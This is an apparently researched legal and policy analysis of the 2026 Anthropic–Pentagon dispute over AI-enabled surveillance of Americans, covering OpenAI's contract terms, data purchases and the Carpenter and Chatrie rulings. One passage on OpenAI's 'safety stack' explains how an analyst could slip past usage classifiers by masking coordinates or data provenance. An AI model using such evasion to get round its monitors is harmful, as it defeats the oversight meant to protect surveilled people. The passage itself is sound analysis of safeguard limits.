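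The argument about accidents has received less attention, but it applies even to an official who means to obey the law. If an analyst lets Claude search several databases for information on a foreign suspect, the model might also retrieve files on the suspect's American neighbours. The analyst might not notice until the files were in a report.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy on January 9, 2026. His memorandum on AI strategy for the Department of War, the name President Trump gave the Defense Department by executive order, called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth ordered officials to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services within 180 days, a deadline of July 8.

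Hegseth also made it easier to combine the department's data. The department's chief digital and AI office could direct the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a valid purpose, subject to security guidelines, and anyone who refused the office's requests had seven days to justify the refusal. The memorandum does not mention data about Americans, but these instructions matter to surveillance because a model can draw more conclusions about a person when it can search several collections at once.

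An "any lawful use" clause lets the department use a model for anything the law permits. No court had ruled on purchases of Americans' data, so in practice the department's own lawyers would decide whether Claude could analyse that data. DIA's 2021 memo suggests they would have allowed it, because the agency concluded there that it needed no warrant to buy or use commercially available data.

Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (February 15, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was pressing four AI companies, Anthropic among them, to accept these terms, including for intelligence collection. It quoted an unnamed senior official as saying that the department was considering ending its relationship with Anthropic.

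### From the ultimatum to the ban

Hegseth met Amodei at the Pentagon on February 24. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, later described the meeting in a sworn statement that the government did not dispute. By her account, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses", though press reports gave the deadline as 5:01 p.m.

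Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for foreign adversaries and others who might sabotage the government's technology. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence.

On February 26, Amodei (2026) answered for the company in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*: "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request". He pointed out that the department's two threats contradicted each other, since under one it would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security and under the other it would treat Claude as essential to national security. He accepted that the department could choose another supplier and offered to help with the transition.

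At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, President Trump announced on Truth Social that he was directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was ordering the supply chain designation and that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. The formal letters are dated March 3, and Anthropic received them the next day.

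In their posts, Trump accused Anthropic of trying to dictate how the military fights, and Hegseth accused it of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Neither post mentions surveillance. The district court later ruled the designation unlawful, but the case was about how the government had treated Anthropic. In her March order, the judge expressly left aside the question of who should decide what the military may do with AI.

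On March 4, Michael emailed that "we are very close here" to agreeing on language, according to a court filing quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported the next day that Amodei had resumed negotiations.

### The data they could not agree on

The best evidence of what divided the two sides on the final afternoon comes largely from unnamed sources. *How talks between Anthropic and the Defense Dept. fell apart* is the fullest account, which Frenkel, Metz and Barnes wrote for The New York Times after interviewing a dozen people with knowledge of the talks. People on both sides told them that only a few words about surveillance remained in dispute.

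Michael was on a call with Anthropic executives when Trump's post appeared. According to people briefed on the negotiations, he said the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow the collection and analysis of unclassified, commercial bulk data on Americans, such as location and web browsing records. Anthropic was willing to let the NSA use its technology on classified material gathered under FISA. In return, it wanted a legally binding promise that the Pentagon would not use the technology on unclassified commercial data. Michael asked to speak to Amodei, who was in another meeting. Soon afterwards, Hegseth announced that the talks were over.

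The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic's killer-robot dispute with the Pentagon* gave a similar account, based on one unnamed source. In earlier drafts, the Pentagon had promised not to use Claude for mass domestic surveillance but qualified the promise with phrases such as "as appropriate". On Friday morning Anthropic heard that the Pentagon would remove those words, but that afternoon it learned that the Pentagon still wanted to analyse bulk data collected from Americans. The Pentagon did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

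The Atlantic added that such data could include a person's chatbot questions, Google searches and credit card transactions. This list of what bulk data might contain does not show that the Pentagon asked for each item. The two articles agree on the main point, although their sources may have overlapped. Circlo, a website that apparently drew on Financial Times reporting, also reported that defence officials wanted to remove contract language limiting "analysis of bulk acquired data".

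Michael has since confirmed part of this on the record. The Republic (2026), an Indiana newspaper, quoted him as saying that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people" with its AI system. Anthropic has disputed parts of his version of the talks. His remark doesn't establish exactly what he asked for on the last call, but it makes it hard to argue that the anonymous sources invented the disagreement over bulk data.

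A company worried about gaps in the law could reasonably draw the line where Anthropic's offer did, even though material gathered under FISA can include the contents of emails and phone calls, which are often more private than a record of where someone has been. FISA provides for a court and binding rules, whereas an agency that buys a broker's file has mainly its own policies to follow.

However, the line did not fully protect Americans, because FISA material includes Americans' messages that were collected incidentally. Even if Anthropic had got everything it reportedly wanted, the NSA could still have used Claude to find Americans in that material, unless the separate ban on mass surveillance covered the search.

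### Amodei's legal claim and Michael's reply

In his February 26 statement, Amodei wrote that "under current law" the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He argued that AI can then assemble scattered, harmless-looking data into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale. He thought such surveillance was legal, to the extent it was, only because the law had not caught up with AI.

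The claim about purchases accurately describes what agencies do and believe they may do, but it is a little too confident as a statement of law, because no court had approved the purchases. Amodei also described the data as coming "from public sources", which is close to the government's own terminology and concedes that the data is public, a point critics of the purchases dispute.

Michael told CBS News on February 26 that the law and Pentagon policies already barred the uses that worried Anthropic (*Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*). The department was willing to acknowledge in writing the federal laws that restrict military surveillance of Americans, but would not write a separate ban into the contract. "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing," he said.

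Anthropic replied that the new language made "virtually no progress" and came with legal wording that would let the department disregard the safeguards at will. Even without that wording, an acknowledgment of existing law would have helped the company very little, because the department could acknowledge every surveillance law and still analyse the data it bought under its manual's definition of publicly available information.

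Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, thought Anthropic's demands essentially matched existing US law, according to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*. She suspected that the Pentagon forced a confrontation partly to avoid setting a precedent for later negotiations. Her view fits autonomous weapons better than surveillance, because a Pentagon directive already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" for those weapons, while Anthropic reportedly wanted to rule out surveillance that the department considered lawful.

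Michael had a better argument about who should make the rules. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to 'cross the Rubicon'*, he said on February 19 that Congress writes surveillance laws and the department follows them. He thought it undemocratic for one company to impose policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". Most people would probably not want a software supplier to decide how the armed forces work, even if they agreed with the supplier.

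Amodei partly agreed. He told CBS that dealing with AI surveillance was "Congress's job" and that Congress should catch up with the technology in the long run, as Nazzaro reported. The two men differed over what should happen in the meantime. A company that refuses to sell for a particular purpose does not change the law for anyone else, and the department remained free to buy another model. Congress had also never clearly endorsed the purchases of data. In 2024 the House passed a bill to require a warrant for many of them, but it did not advance in the Senate.

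Michael called the surveillance issue a "red herring". "We're not the FBI, we're not the Department of Homeland Security," he told Pirate Wires, adding that mass surveillance was not the Pentagon's business. That fairly describes the department's main job, but the DIA and the NSA are both part of the department and have bought data about Americans. Pirate Wires also reported that the department uses commercially obtained data to build better intelligence profiles, which the outlet described as a matter of understanding how people generally behave.

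He also accused Anthropic of hypocrisy, since AI companies themselves buy databases and scrape the internet on a huge scale. The complaint has some merit as a point about privacy but little bearing on the legal question. The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, largely because companies cannot arrest people.

### Jeff Dean's constitutional claim

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, made a stronger legal claim than Amodei. On about February 25, he replied on X to a comment by Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works at OpenAI. Dean wrote that mass surveillance violates the Fourth Amendment and has a chilling effect on freedom of expression, and that surveillance systems are prone to misuse for political or discriminatory purposes.

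Dean's sentence states what many people assume about the Constitution, but courts have not gone that far. He is a computer scientist, not a lawyer, and he was writing a social media post, so it would be unfair to read his words like a legal brief.

*Carpenter* protected location records that police demand from a phone company, but reading public posts was probably not a search, and courts had not settled whether bulk purchases were. If a judge held that the Pentagon's purchases were searches, the government would probably rely on the exception for foreign intelligence. Dean's claim is much stronger if a search has occurred and no exception applies.

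The law professors Friedman and Citron (2024) came fairly close to Dean's position after studying the history of bulk surveillance. They argued that Congress had made clear, in one incident after another, that indiscriminate collection of Americans' data was "unacceptable, unlawful, and of dubious constitutionality". But their claim is more cautious than Dean's post, because "dubious" leaves room for a court to disagree, and because they were describing the judgment of Congress, which does not have the last word on what the Constitution means.

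Dean's point about free expression is easier to defend as a description of how people behave. In 2016 the legal scholar Jonathon Penney reported that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the Snowden revelations of June 2013. People who avoid Wikipedia articles because they think someone is watching may well avoid protests too.

Winning a case on that basis is much harder, as the activists in *Laird v. Tatum* found. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court also dismissed a suit by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who could not prove that the NSA was collecting their communications. An opinion article in the Deseret News (2026) called the result "a closed loop", because people cannot challenge surveillance they cannot prove. Neither decision held that the surveillance was lawful, so they don't refute Dean, but they help explain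 why courts have rarely tested claims like his.

Dean and Michael took opposite sides in the dispute, but both said that existing law forbids mass surveillance of Americans. Dean treated the legal ban as a reason for AI companies to worry about the practice, whereas Michael used it to argue against adding a further ban to a contract. Neither defined "mass surveillance", so the agency in the protest example could be conducting it as Dean used the term but not as Michael did.

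In March, Dean signed a brief that employees of Google and OpenAI filed in a personal capacity, supporting Anthropic against the supply chain designation. According to Michael, Google itself had agreed to the Pentagon's terms. Because the brief was about the designation, the court did not need to decide whether Dean was right about the Fourth Amendment.

### JD Vance on companies and privacy

Vice President JD Vance also talked about AI surveillance that month, but his concern was surveillance by companies. The Daily Signal's *Vance Rejects Midterm Poll* (2026) dates his Fox News interview with Martha MacCallum to February 17. "I worry about companies using artificial intelligence to surveil Americans," he said, as quoted in MEAWW's *'The worst': JD Vance takes aim at Fox News polling* (2026). "I worry about invasions of privacy, and I worry a lot about political bias."

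Vance gave the example of Google, which he accused of favouring the left in its search results in 2020 and 2021. Market Realist's *JD Vance is worried about companies quietly using AI to monitor Americans* (2026) also interprets his remarks as being about private companies. In the remarks MEAWW reported, he did not mention Anthropic or the Pentagon, or discuss government surveillance. He said the White House was "on top of" the risks.

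Citing Vance as a critic of the Pentagon's position would therefore be a mistake. His remarks are consistent with Michael's, since Vance distrusted technology companies with Americans' data and Michael did not want a technology company to limit what the military could do. In a separate interview, Vance told the radio host Glenn Beck that American dominance in AI was critical for military defence, according to Blaze Media's *'Full pedal to the metal'*.

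Private and government surveillance are harder to separate in practice, because the companies that track Americans also supply the brokers who sell to the government. The Constitution would not stop the private tracking that worried Vance, so Congress or the states would have to pass privacy laws. A law that prevented a weather app from selling its users' locations would also leave the agency in the protest example with less data to buy.

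In June 2026, a presidential memorandum banned the use of advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" on US citizens, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The wording follows Michael's approach in February. An agency could read the ban as not covering its data purchases if its lawyers consider them lawful and its superiors have authorised them.

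## Lawful or not: the reporting and the OpenAI contract, March to May 2026

Within hours of the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsing on February 27, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for classified military work. The agreement let the Pentagon use them for "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI said it also ruled out mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon already considered such surveillance illegal. Reporters spent the next week asking lawyers and former officials whether the law was that clear.

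### Two articles in two days

On March 5, Bang and Gallagher of Bloomberg described the government's purchases of location and browsing data as lightly regulated. They presented this more as a gap in the rules than a violation of them, and most of the people they quoted were worried about what the data reveals.

Sauvik Das, who studies human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, told them that language models create "new types of risks" because they can infer a person's character or political leanings from data that mentions neither. He called the data market "as greedy as possible", since companies collect whatever might be useful later. Nicole Alvarez of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, pointed out that location data can reveal that someone has been talking to a lawyer or a reporter. If one of the protesters in the example visited a defence lawyer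 the next morning, the same file would probably show it.

In favor of the purchases, Bloomberg also reported that they can produce intelligence on foreign adversaries, terrorists and criminals, and that government task forces have warned for decades that American agencies would fall behind if they ignored openly available sources. The Defense Department did not respond to the reporters' questions.

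The following day, MIT Technology Review published Michelle Kim's *Is the Pentagon allowed to surveil Americans with AI?* (2026), which concluded that the answer was "not straightforward" because many things that ordinary people consider surveillance are not surveillance under the law. Her main legal source, University of Minnesota law professor Alan Rozenshtein, told her that the government can collect "a huge amount of information" about Americans that neither the Fourth Amendment nor any statute regulates. He said AI matters because it can combine details that are too harmless to be regulated individually and give the government powers it did not have before.

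Kim added that the government can do whatever it wants with information it has collected lawfully, including feeding it to an AI system. That is close to the usual legal view but slightly too broad. The Privacy Act restricts records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, and the judge in Hasbajrami's case thought that searching stored messages for information about an American presumptively required a warrant. An analyst who asked a model to list the protesters might well violate the Privacy Act. But neither rule comes close to a general limit on what agencies may do with purchased data.

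### Who disagreed about the law

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the department agreed with his company's principles and "reflects them in law and policy". Amodei had written a few days earlier that, to the extent that AI surveillance was legal, it was only because the law had fallen behind. Kim presented the two men as opposites, but whether they disagreed about the law depends on what Altman meant by surveillance.

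If Altman meant tapping Americans' phones without a court order, Amodei would presumably have agreed that the law generally forbids it. If he meant buying a year of phone location data and asking a model about it, he was contradicting the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which told Congress in 2021 that it needed no warrant to buy or use such data. So either Altman and Amodei were using the same word for different things, or Altman had misread the Pentagon's legal position.

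Rozenshtein and Amodei broadly agreed. Rozenshtein told Kim that "the law has not caught up with technological reality". Samir Jain, vice president of policy at the Center for Democracy & Technology, took the same view in a Fortune article, *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026). He said that agencies can lawfully buy data from brokers, and that an agency that buys enough of it and analyses it with AI may "in effect" be conducting mass surveillance without breaking any law. On March 16, the Center joined the ACLU in asking a federal appeals court to accept a brief explaining why they thought existing law was inadequate (ACLU, 2026).

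All of them used "surveillance" in its everyday sense and thought the law permitted much of it. They were right about how agencies behave, but no court had upheld the purchases.

Michael Dorf, a constitutional scholar at Cornell, wrote in a blog post, *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026), that mass surveillance "is not lawful". The summary of his longer column, *What the Impasse Between the Defense Department and Anthropic Implies*, makes the more cautious claim that such surveillance "may already be unlawful" under the Fourth Amendment. The cautious claim is easier to defend. *Carpenter* gives Dorf a reasonable argument about location records, but in March 2026 nobody had tested it on records that an agency bought.

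Dorf's main question was why Anthropic would risk its business with the government over a seemingly redundant clause. If mass surveillance is unlawful, a contract that allows only lawful purposes already excludes it. He answered that Anthropic rightly distrusted the department to interpret the law correctly. An express ban lets a supplier object to a particular use without first winning an argument about the Fourth Amendment. That is a good reply to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who had argued in February that the law already made a further ban unnecessary.

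Dorf also inferred from the department's refusal that Trump and Hegseth wanted to use AI for mass surveillance, but this inference is weaker. Officials had given another reason for refusing, that no supplier should dictate terms to the military, and three days after the talks failed the department accepted a clause from OpenAI about purchased data. The reports that the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it analyse bulk data are better evidence for his suspicion than the refusal is.

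Orin Kerr, a leading Fourth Amendment scholar, takes nearly the opposite position on purchases. According to *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a critical review of his book *The Digital Fourth Amendment* in the Michigan Law Review, Kerr would leave the government's purchases of private online data outside the amendment and thinks they are of little concern. That position conflicts with Dorf's on the protest example. The review praises the book but argues that Kerr overlooks surveillance outside criminal investigations and surveillance that police tend to hide from judges. Military purchases are a fair example, since they seldom lead to a trial.

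Two former Pentagon officials talked more about how the department works than about the Constitution. Loren Voss, a former military intelligence officer, told Kim that collecting information on Americans "has to be for a very specific subset of missions", which might include investigating an American who is working for a foreign government. She accepted that a targeted inquiry can grow into a wider one and that this makes people nervous. Michael Horowitz, who had told Axios that the department's existing policies were sufficient, attributed the dispute to "personalities and politics". As evidence, he cited Anthropic's willingness to help the Pentagon with models for autonomous weapons, which has little to do with surveillance.

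Rozenshtein could accept everything Voss said about missions. He was describing what the Constitution and statutes regulate, while the limits she described come largely from an executive order and the Pentagon's own manual. They differ on how far the public should rely on rules that the department can rewrite. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, took a middle position. He told Axios that the Pentagon could reasonably want full control of its tools within the law, but that the lack of clear, current rules for advanced AI had created distrust on both sides.

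### OpenAI's first version

OpenAI published excerpts from its contract on February 28. The contract permitted use for "all lawful purposes". A later paragraph on intelligence work required "any handling of private information" to comply with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Executive Order 12333, the National Security Act of 1947 and Pentagon directives "requiring a defined foreign intelligence purpose". It also barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information as consistent with these authorities".

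If the agency in the protest example had fed its year of location records into an OpenAI model under these terms, its lawyers could have argued that the paragraph did not apply because the broker's file contained no "private" information. The Pentagon's manual classes anything the public can buy as publicly available. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Axios, reported that the original language did not prevent the use of personal data from brokers.

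If the first argument failed, they could have argued that the monitoring was not "unconstrained," because making analysts type a justification before each search constrains it at least a little. EFF asked what "unconstrained" meant, "and according to whom?" The requirement of a foreign intelligence purpose would have helped the protesters more, because a demonstration outside city hall is hard to describe as foreign. But the executive order already contained much the same requirement, so OpenAI had gained no protection there beyond existing law.

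According to Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, a source told The Verge that every part of the terms came down to letting the military do whatever was "technically legal". The published excerpts support the source's description on surveillance.

ChatGPT uninstalls rose by nearly 300 percent after the deal, according to early reports cited by EFF, and protesters chalked questions about red lines on the ground around OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. Altman conceded that the deal had been "opportunistic and sloppy". In a statement quoted by TechRadar, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the wording left legitimate questions open about "novel ways that AI could potentially enable legal surveillance", the same gap in the law that Amodei described.

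### The amendment of March 2

OpenAI and the department then added two sentences to the contract. The first bars the department, "consistent with applicable laws", from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". In the second, which begins "for the avoidance of doubt", the department says it "understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of the same people, including through "the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

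| | Published February 28 | Added March 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Data covered | "Private information" | Purchased "personal or identifiable information" |
| Conduct barred | "Unconstrained monitoring" | Intentional domestic surveillance, including deliberate tracking or monitoring |
| Pentagon intelligence agencies | No exclusion in the published clauses | No access without OpenAI's further agreement |

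The mention of purchased data was a gain, since Anthropic's talks had reportedly failed over that issue. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who works on AI, called the new surveillance language a significant improvement. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, also preferred it to the old version but thought the word "intentionally" left the government enormous leeway.

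### A city's location records under the new wording

Suppose a military command buys the records in the protest example and an analyst asks an OpenAI model the question about city hall. The command has clearly acquired the data commercially. It would have difficulty arguing that the data is not "personal or identifiable" while using it to identify the phones' owners. But the published clauses do not define that phrase, and the command's lawyers might say that a list of device numbers and coordinates falls outside it.

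The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave more room for legal argument. EFF objected that the government has for years described its collection of Americans' communications as incidental, and therefore unintentional. Laperruque applied the point to a Muslim prayer app whose location data U.S. Special Operations Command bought. If only 1 percent of the app's 98 million users were American, the military would have received location data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without deliberately tracking any of them.

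The argument works best for a worldwide dataset. Someone who buys a file covering one American city knows that most of the people in it are Americans, although the command might still say it was looking only for foreign spies near a base. Even if that excused the purchase, it would not excuse an analyst's search for who attended a protest, because identifying the attendees is the purpose of that search.

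The lawyers could then rely on the government's view that searching data it already holds is not "surveillance". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, suggested a similar argument about the other two verbs, "tracking" and "monitoring". Both may imply watching someone over time, in which case asking a single question would be neither.

The contract's phrase "procurement or use" is fairly strong evidence against the government's view, because there was little reason to mention the use of purchased data if only the purchase counted. Carson's argument also fits the example badly, since the model has to analyze months of movements to determine where each phone is overnight. It would fit better if the analyst asked only which phones were near the building that afternoon and got the names from another program.

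The opening words, "consistent with applicable laws", are the most troublesome. They may mean that the ban applies alongside the listed laws, or that it forbids only what those laws already forbid. EFF complained that the government has long read surveillance law loosely and does not take such a phrase to mean "no domestic surveillance". On the second reading, an agency that believes it can lawfully search purchased data without a warrant could do so, and the amendment would have changed almost nothing.

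Courts generally try not to read a contract in a way that makes one of its terms pointless, which favours OpenAI. It would be odd for the second sentence to rule out purchased data if the parties meant to allow whatever the law allowed. But Carson noticed that the sentence records only what "the Department understands", which is weaker than a plain prohibition.

The amended contract probably forbids the protest search. But the department could run the search without winning a lawsuit, as long as one of its own lawyers found one of these arguments good enough. Tillipman told Kim that the Pentagon would use the technology for "what it perceives to be lawful" regardless of what OpenAI put in the agreement.

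The clause may not protect some of the protesters, because a foreign student or an undocumented immigrant might not count as a "U.S. person". Since a phone's coordinates do not reveal its owner's citizenship, an agency could say it was looking for the foreigners and had collected the Americans' data incidentally.

### The intelligence agencies

OpenAI also announced that the department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the company's services, and that any services to them would require "a new agreement". Altman wrote on X, in a post Townhall reproduced, that such services would require "a follow-on modification to our contract". A modification sounds easier to make than a new agreement, though OpenAI would presumably have to consent to either. The two sentences of the contract that OpenAI published do not contain the exclusion, and the company has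 not released the rest. The Intercept (2026) complained that the public had to take OpenAI's word for the terms.

The exclusion matters because the NSA and DIA have bought data about Americans. Laperruque considered it meaningful but wanted to know how it would apply to joint task forces that include intelligence staff, and whether an intelligence agency could ask another part of the department to run a search on its behalf. The exclusion probably would not apply to Special Operations Command, which bought the prayer app data, because it is a military command and not an intelligence agency.

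Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, had earlier described the exclusion more narrowly. She told Brown that the contract did not cover work under Title 50 of the U.S. Code, which generally governs intelligence gathering and covert action. Military operations generally come under Title 10. Nolan reported that legal scholars find the two increasingly hard to tell apart, and that DIA works under both. A ban on Title 50 work would therefore not necessarily stop DIA from analysing a broker's file in support of a military operation. Jain said that such a ban would reduce the range of possible uses but "doesn't solve the problem". Excluding agencies by name is safer for that reason, provided the exclusion covers DIA, as Laperruque assumed it did.

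OpenAI and its critics also disagreed about what happens if the rules change. The company says its contract refers to surveillance laws and policies "as they exist today", so a looser policy adopted later would not affect the contract. Jain replied that nothing OpenAI had released would prevent the policies from changing. The published clauses favour Jain. They give the date of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but on intelligence they refer only to "applicable" directives, which could easily mean whichever are in force at the time. The unpublished part of the contract may contain a provision that settles the matter.

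### Technical safeguards and OpenAI's staff

In response to doubts about the contract's wording, OpenAI says it does not depend on the wording alone. The department can use the models only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs a "safety stack", software layers meant to detect and block forbidden uses. The stack includes classifiers, programs that sort requests into acceptable and unacceptable. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and safety researchers, also cleared, are to be "in the loop". The company says these measures will let it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines.

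If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI will know considerably more than Anthropic did, since Anthropic could not see the risk scores its own military model produced. Kim found it unclear, though, how much OpenAI's employees would be able to see and whether the contract lets the company block a legal use. Tillipman pointed out that the published terms let the department use the system for all lawful purposes, while OpenAI says it has full control over the safety stack. The public does not know which provision would prevail if the stack blocked a lawful search.

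Classifiers also have limits, because a request may not show where the people are or how the agency got the data. A request to list the phones near a building on a certain afternoon could concern a militia abroad or a protest in Ohio. Coordinates would show the location, but an analyst could replace them with numbered zones before giving the data to the model. The file also may not show whether the agency bought the data or obtained it under a court order. An engineer working beside the analyst might ask, which is a good reason to have one there.

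The company also says that it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, "as with any contract". But Tillipman pointed out that a government contractor generally cannot terminate over a government breach, although some special kinds of agreement allow it. A company that stopped work and then lost the argument over "intentionally" might owe large damages, so the ambiguous wording would also weaken the threat to leave.

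Stronger enforcement would let a private company switch off its technology while the military was using it to protect the country, and Voss told Kim that nobody should want that. She thought Congress should set the hard limits instead. EFF, which distrusts the Pentagon much more than Voss does, also wanted "strong, enforceable legal limits" and did not think the public should have to rely on chief executives to protect its civil liberties.

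### Senator Wyden's letter

On March 4, Senator Wyden wrote to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. According to his office's *Wyden Questions Major AI Companies About Federal Contracts After Pentagon Bans Anthropic*, he asked whether the companies' agreements with American and foreign governments prohibited specific uses. Bang and Gallagher report that these included analysing commercial location and browsing data.

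This question was better than asking whether a company opposes mass surveillance, because a company can answer it without defining the term. Wyden also accepted that the practices at issue "may be technically legal", a position closer to Amodei's than to Altman's. He objected to them because they violate privacy, undermine democracy or threaten human rights.

OpenAI had partly answered Wyden two days before he wrote, by publishing its clause on purchased data. But that clause binds only the Defense Department, not the FBI, the Internal Revenue Service or Customs and Border Protection, all of which Wyden named as buyers of Americans' data. The four companies do not appear to have published replies to the letter.

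Other senators followed. On March 23 Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, opened an investigation into both Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk and OpenAI's contract. Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren Opens Investigation into Pentagon’s Designation of Anthropic As National Security Risk* (2026) quotes her concern that the department was trying to "strong-arm American companies" into supplying tools to spy on citizens. Two days later, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), Warner and five other Democrats wrote to six companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, to ask what internal controls they had in case the department misused their technology. This question bears on the weakest part of OpenAI's account, because a ban is of little use if the supplier cannot detect a breach.

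### The agreements of May

In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" of their AI. The phrase is close to the "any lawful use" language that Hegseth ordered in January for every AI contract. The word "operational" probably restricts little, because a commander could call looking for threats to a base an operation and searching protesters' phones part of it.

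The phrase "lawful operational use" does not mention purchased data, and it does not by itself include a surveillance clause. Some of the eight companies may still have received a clause similar to OpenAI's, because OpenAI had asked the department to offer every AI company the same terms. Just Security wrote in July that AI companies other than Anthropic had mostly gone along with the Pentagon's standard.

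The department said the agreements would give it a variety of suppliers and prevent "vendor lock", or dependence on a single company. In a letter dated July 2, Warren (2026) wrote that the department appeared to be using its negotiations with other suppliers to press Anthropic into giving up its limits. Both explanations could be true, since a buyer with eight suppliers can more easily refuse the conditions of a ninth. Warren also noted that the department regularly acquires vast commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data, and argued that permitting all lawful uses left "the door wide open" to violations of civil liberties.

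A supplier with no more than a "lawful use" clause could object to the protest search only by arguing that the search was illegal. In May 2026, *Carpenter* and Dorf's argument would have supported that claim, but the department's lawyers would have disputed it.

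## The Supreme Court protects location records: Chatrie, June 2026

In the spring of 2026, the argument that agencies needed a warrant to buy phone location data rested mainly on *Carpenter*, which concerned at least a week of one suspect's records. On June 29, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court extended *Carpenter*'s protection to two hours of records about people near a bank. *Chatrie* is closer to the protest example than *Carpenter* was, because the police started with a place and a time and wanted to know who had been there. But the police got their records with a warrant, while the agency in the example buys them.

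### A robbery and a circle on a map

At about 4:50 p.m. on May 20, 2019, a man at a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, gave a teller a note demanding $100,000. He then pulled out a gun, forced the manager to open a safe and left on foot with $195,000. Witnesses and camera footage showed that he had come from the corner of the church next door and seemed to be talking on a phone, but the police had no suspect.

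In June a magistrate issued the police a geofence warrant addressed to Google. With a geofence warrant, police name a place and a period and ask whose phones were there, rather than naming a suspect and asking where that person went, as they usually do. Google could answer because its optional Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within roughly 20 metres, even when the owner was not using the phone. More than 500 million people had switched it on.

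The officers drew a circle with a radius of 150 metres around the credit union, which also took in the church. The process had three steps:

1. Google handed over location data, without names, for every phone it found inside the circle between 4:20 and 5:20 p.m. There were 19 users.
2. The officers chose nine of them, and Google supplied those users' movements between 3:50 and 5:50 p.m., including outside the circle.
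3. The officers chose three of the nine, and Google identified them.

One of the three was Okello Chatrie. His phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed towards a residential area immediately afterwards. After further police work, a federal grand jury charged him with robbery and firearms offences. His lawyer, Adam Unikowsky, told the justices that most of the 19 users had simply been sitting in church, according to the Supreme Court's official transcript of the argument, *Okello T. Chatrie v. United States* (2026).

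Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved Location History onto users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. That change did not affect the location data that brokers hold, so police who would once have sent Google a warrant may now have more reason to buy that data.

### Why two hours was enough

The trial judge thought the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. A panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, ruled that there had been no search. The full court then split seven to seven on whether there had been one.

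The Supreme Court ruled six to three that police conducted a search when they acquired Chatrie's location data. Justice Elena Kagan wrote the majority opinion, which Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Sotomayor, Kavanaugh and Jackson joined. Justice Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search but reasoned from property law. As Macdonald (2026) pointed out in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail*, the ruling does not ban police access to location histories. Police normally need a valid warrant, though Kagan left room for exceptions in emergencies.

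*Carpenter* had left open whether police could look at less than a week of records without a warrant. The government argued that they could, because a few hours of movements reveal little about a person's life. Kagan disagreed, because a single trip to a psychiatrist or a criminal defence lawyer can be intensely private, and police with access to Location History can choose the hours that matter, such as those of a political rally. She also refused to measure searches by the amount of information they produce; the recordings in *Katz* lasted only 18 minutes.

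Her most important reason was that the two hours came from a database with a complete record of people's movements, from which police could pick any period. She thought the ability to select the useful hours was "more a practical benefit to the government" than a limit on its power.

The government also conceded that tracking someone into a private home for two hours would probably be a search, but pointed out that Chatrie had not gone home. Officers cannot know where someone went until they look at the data, and the data they received at the second step showed other people's trips to private homes, a school and a hospital.

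| | *Carpenter* (2018) | *Chatrie* (2026) | Protest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A known suspect | A place and a time | A place and a time |
| Period covered by the ruling or purchase | Seven days or more | Two hours | One year |
| Precision | An area of one-eighth to four square miles | About 20 metres | Depends on the app |
| How the government got the records | Court order, without probable cause | Warrant | Purchase |

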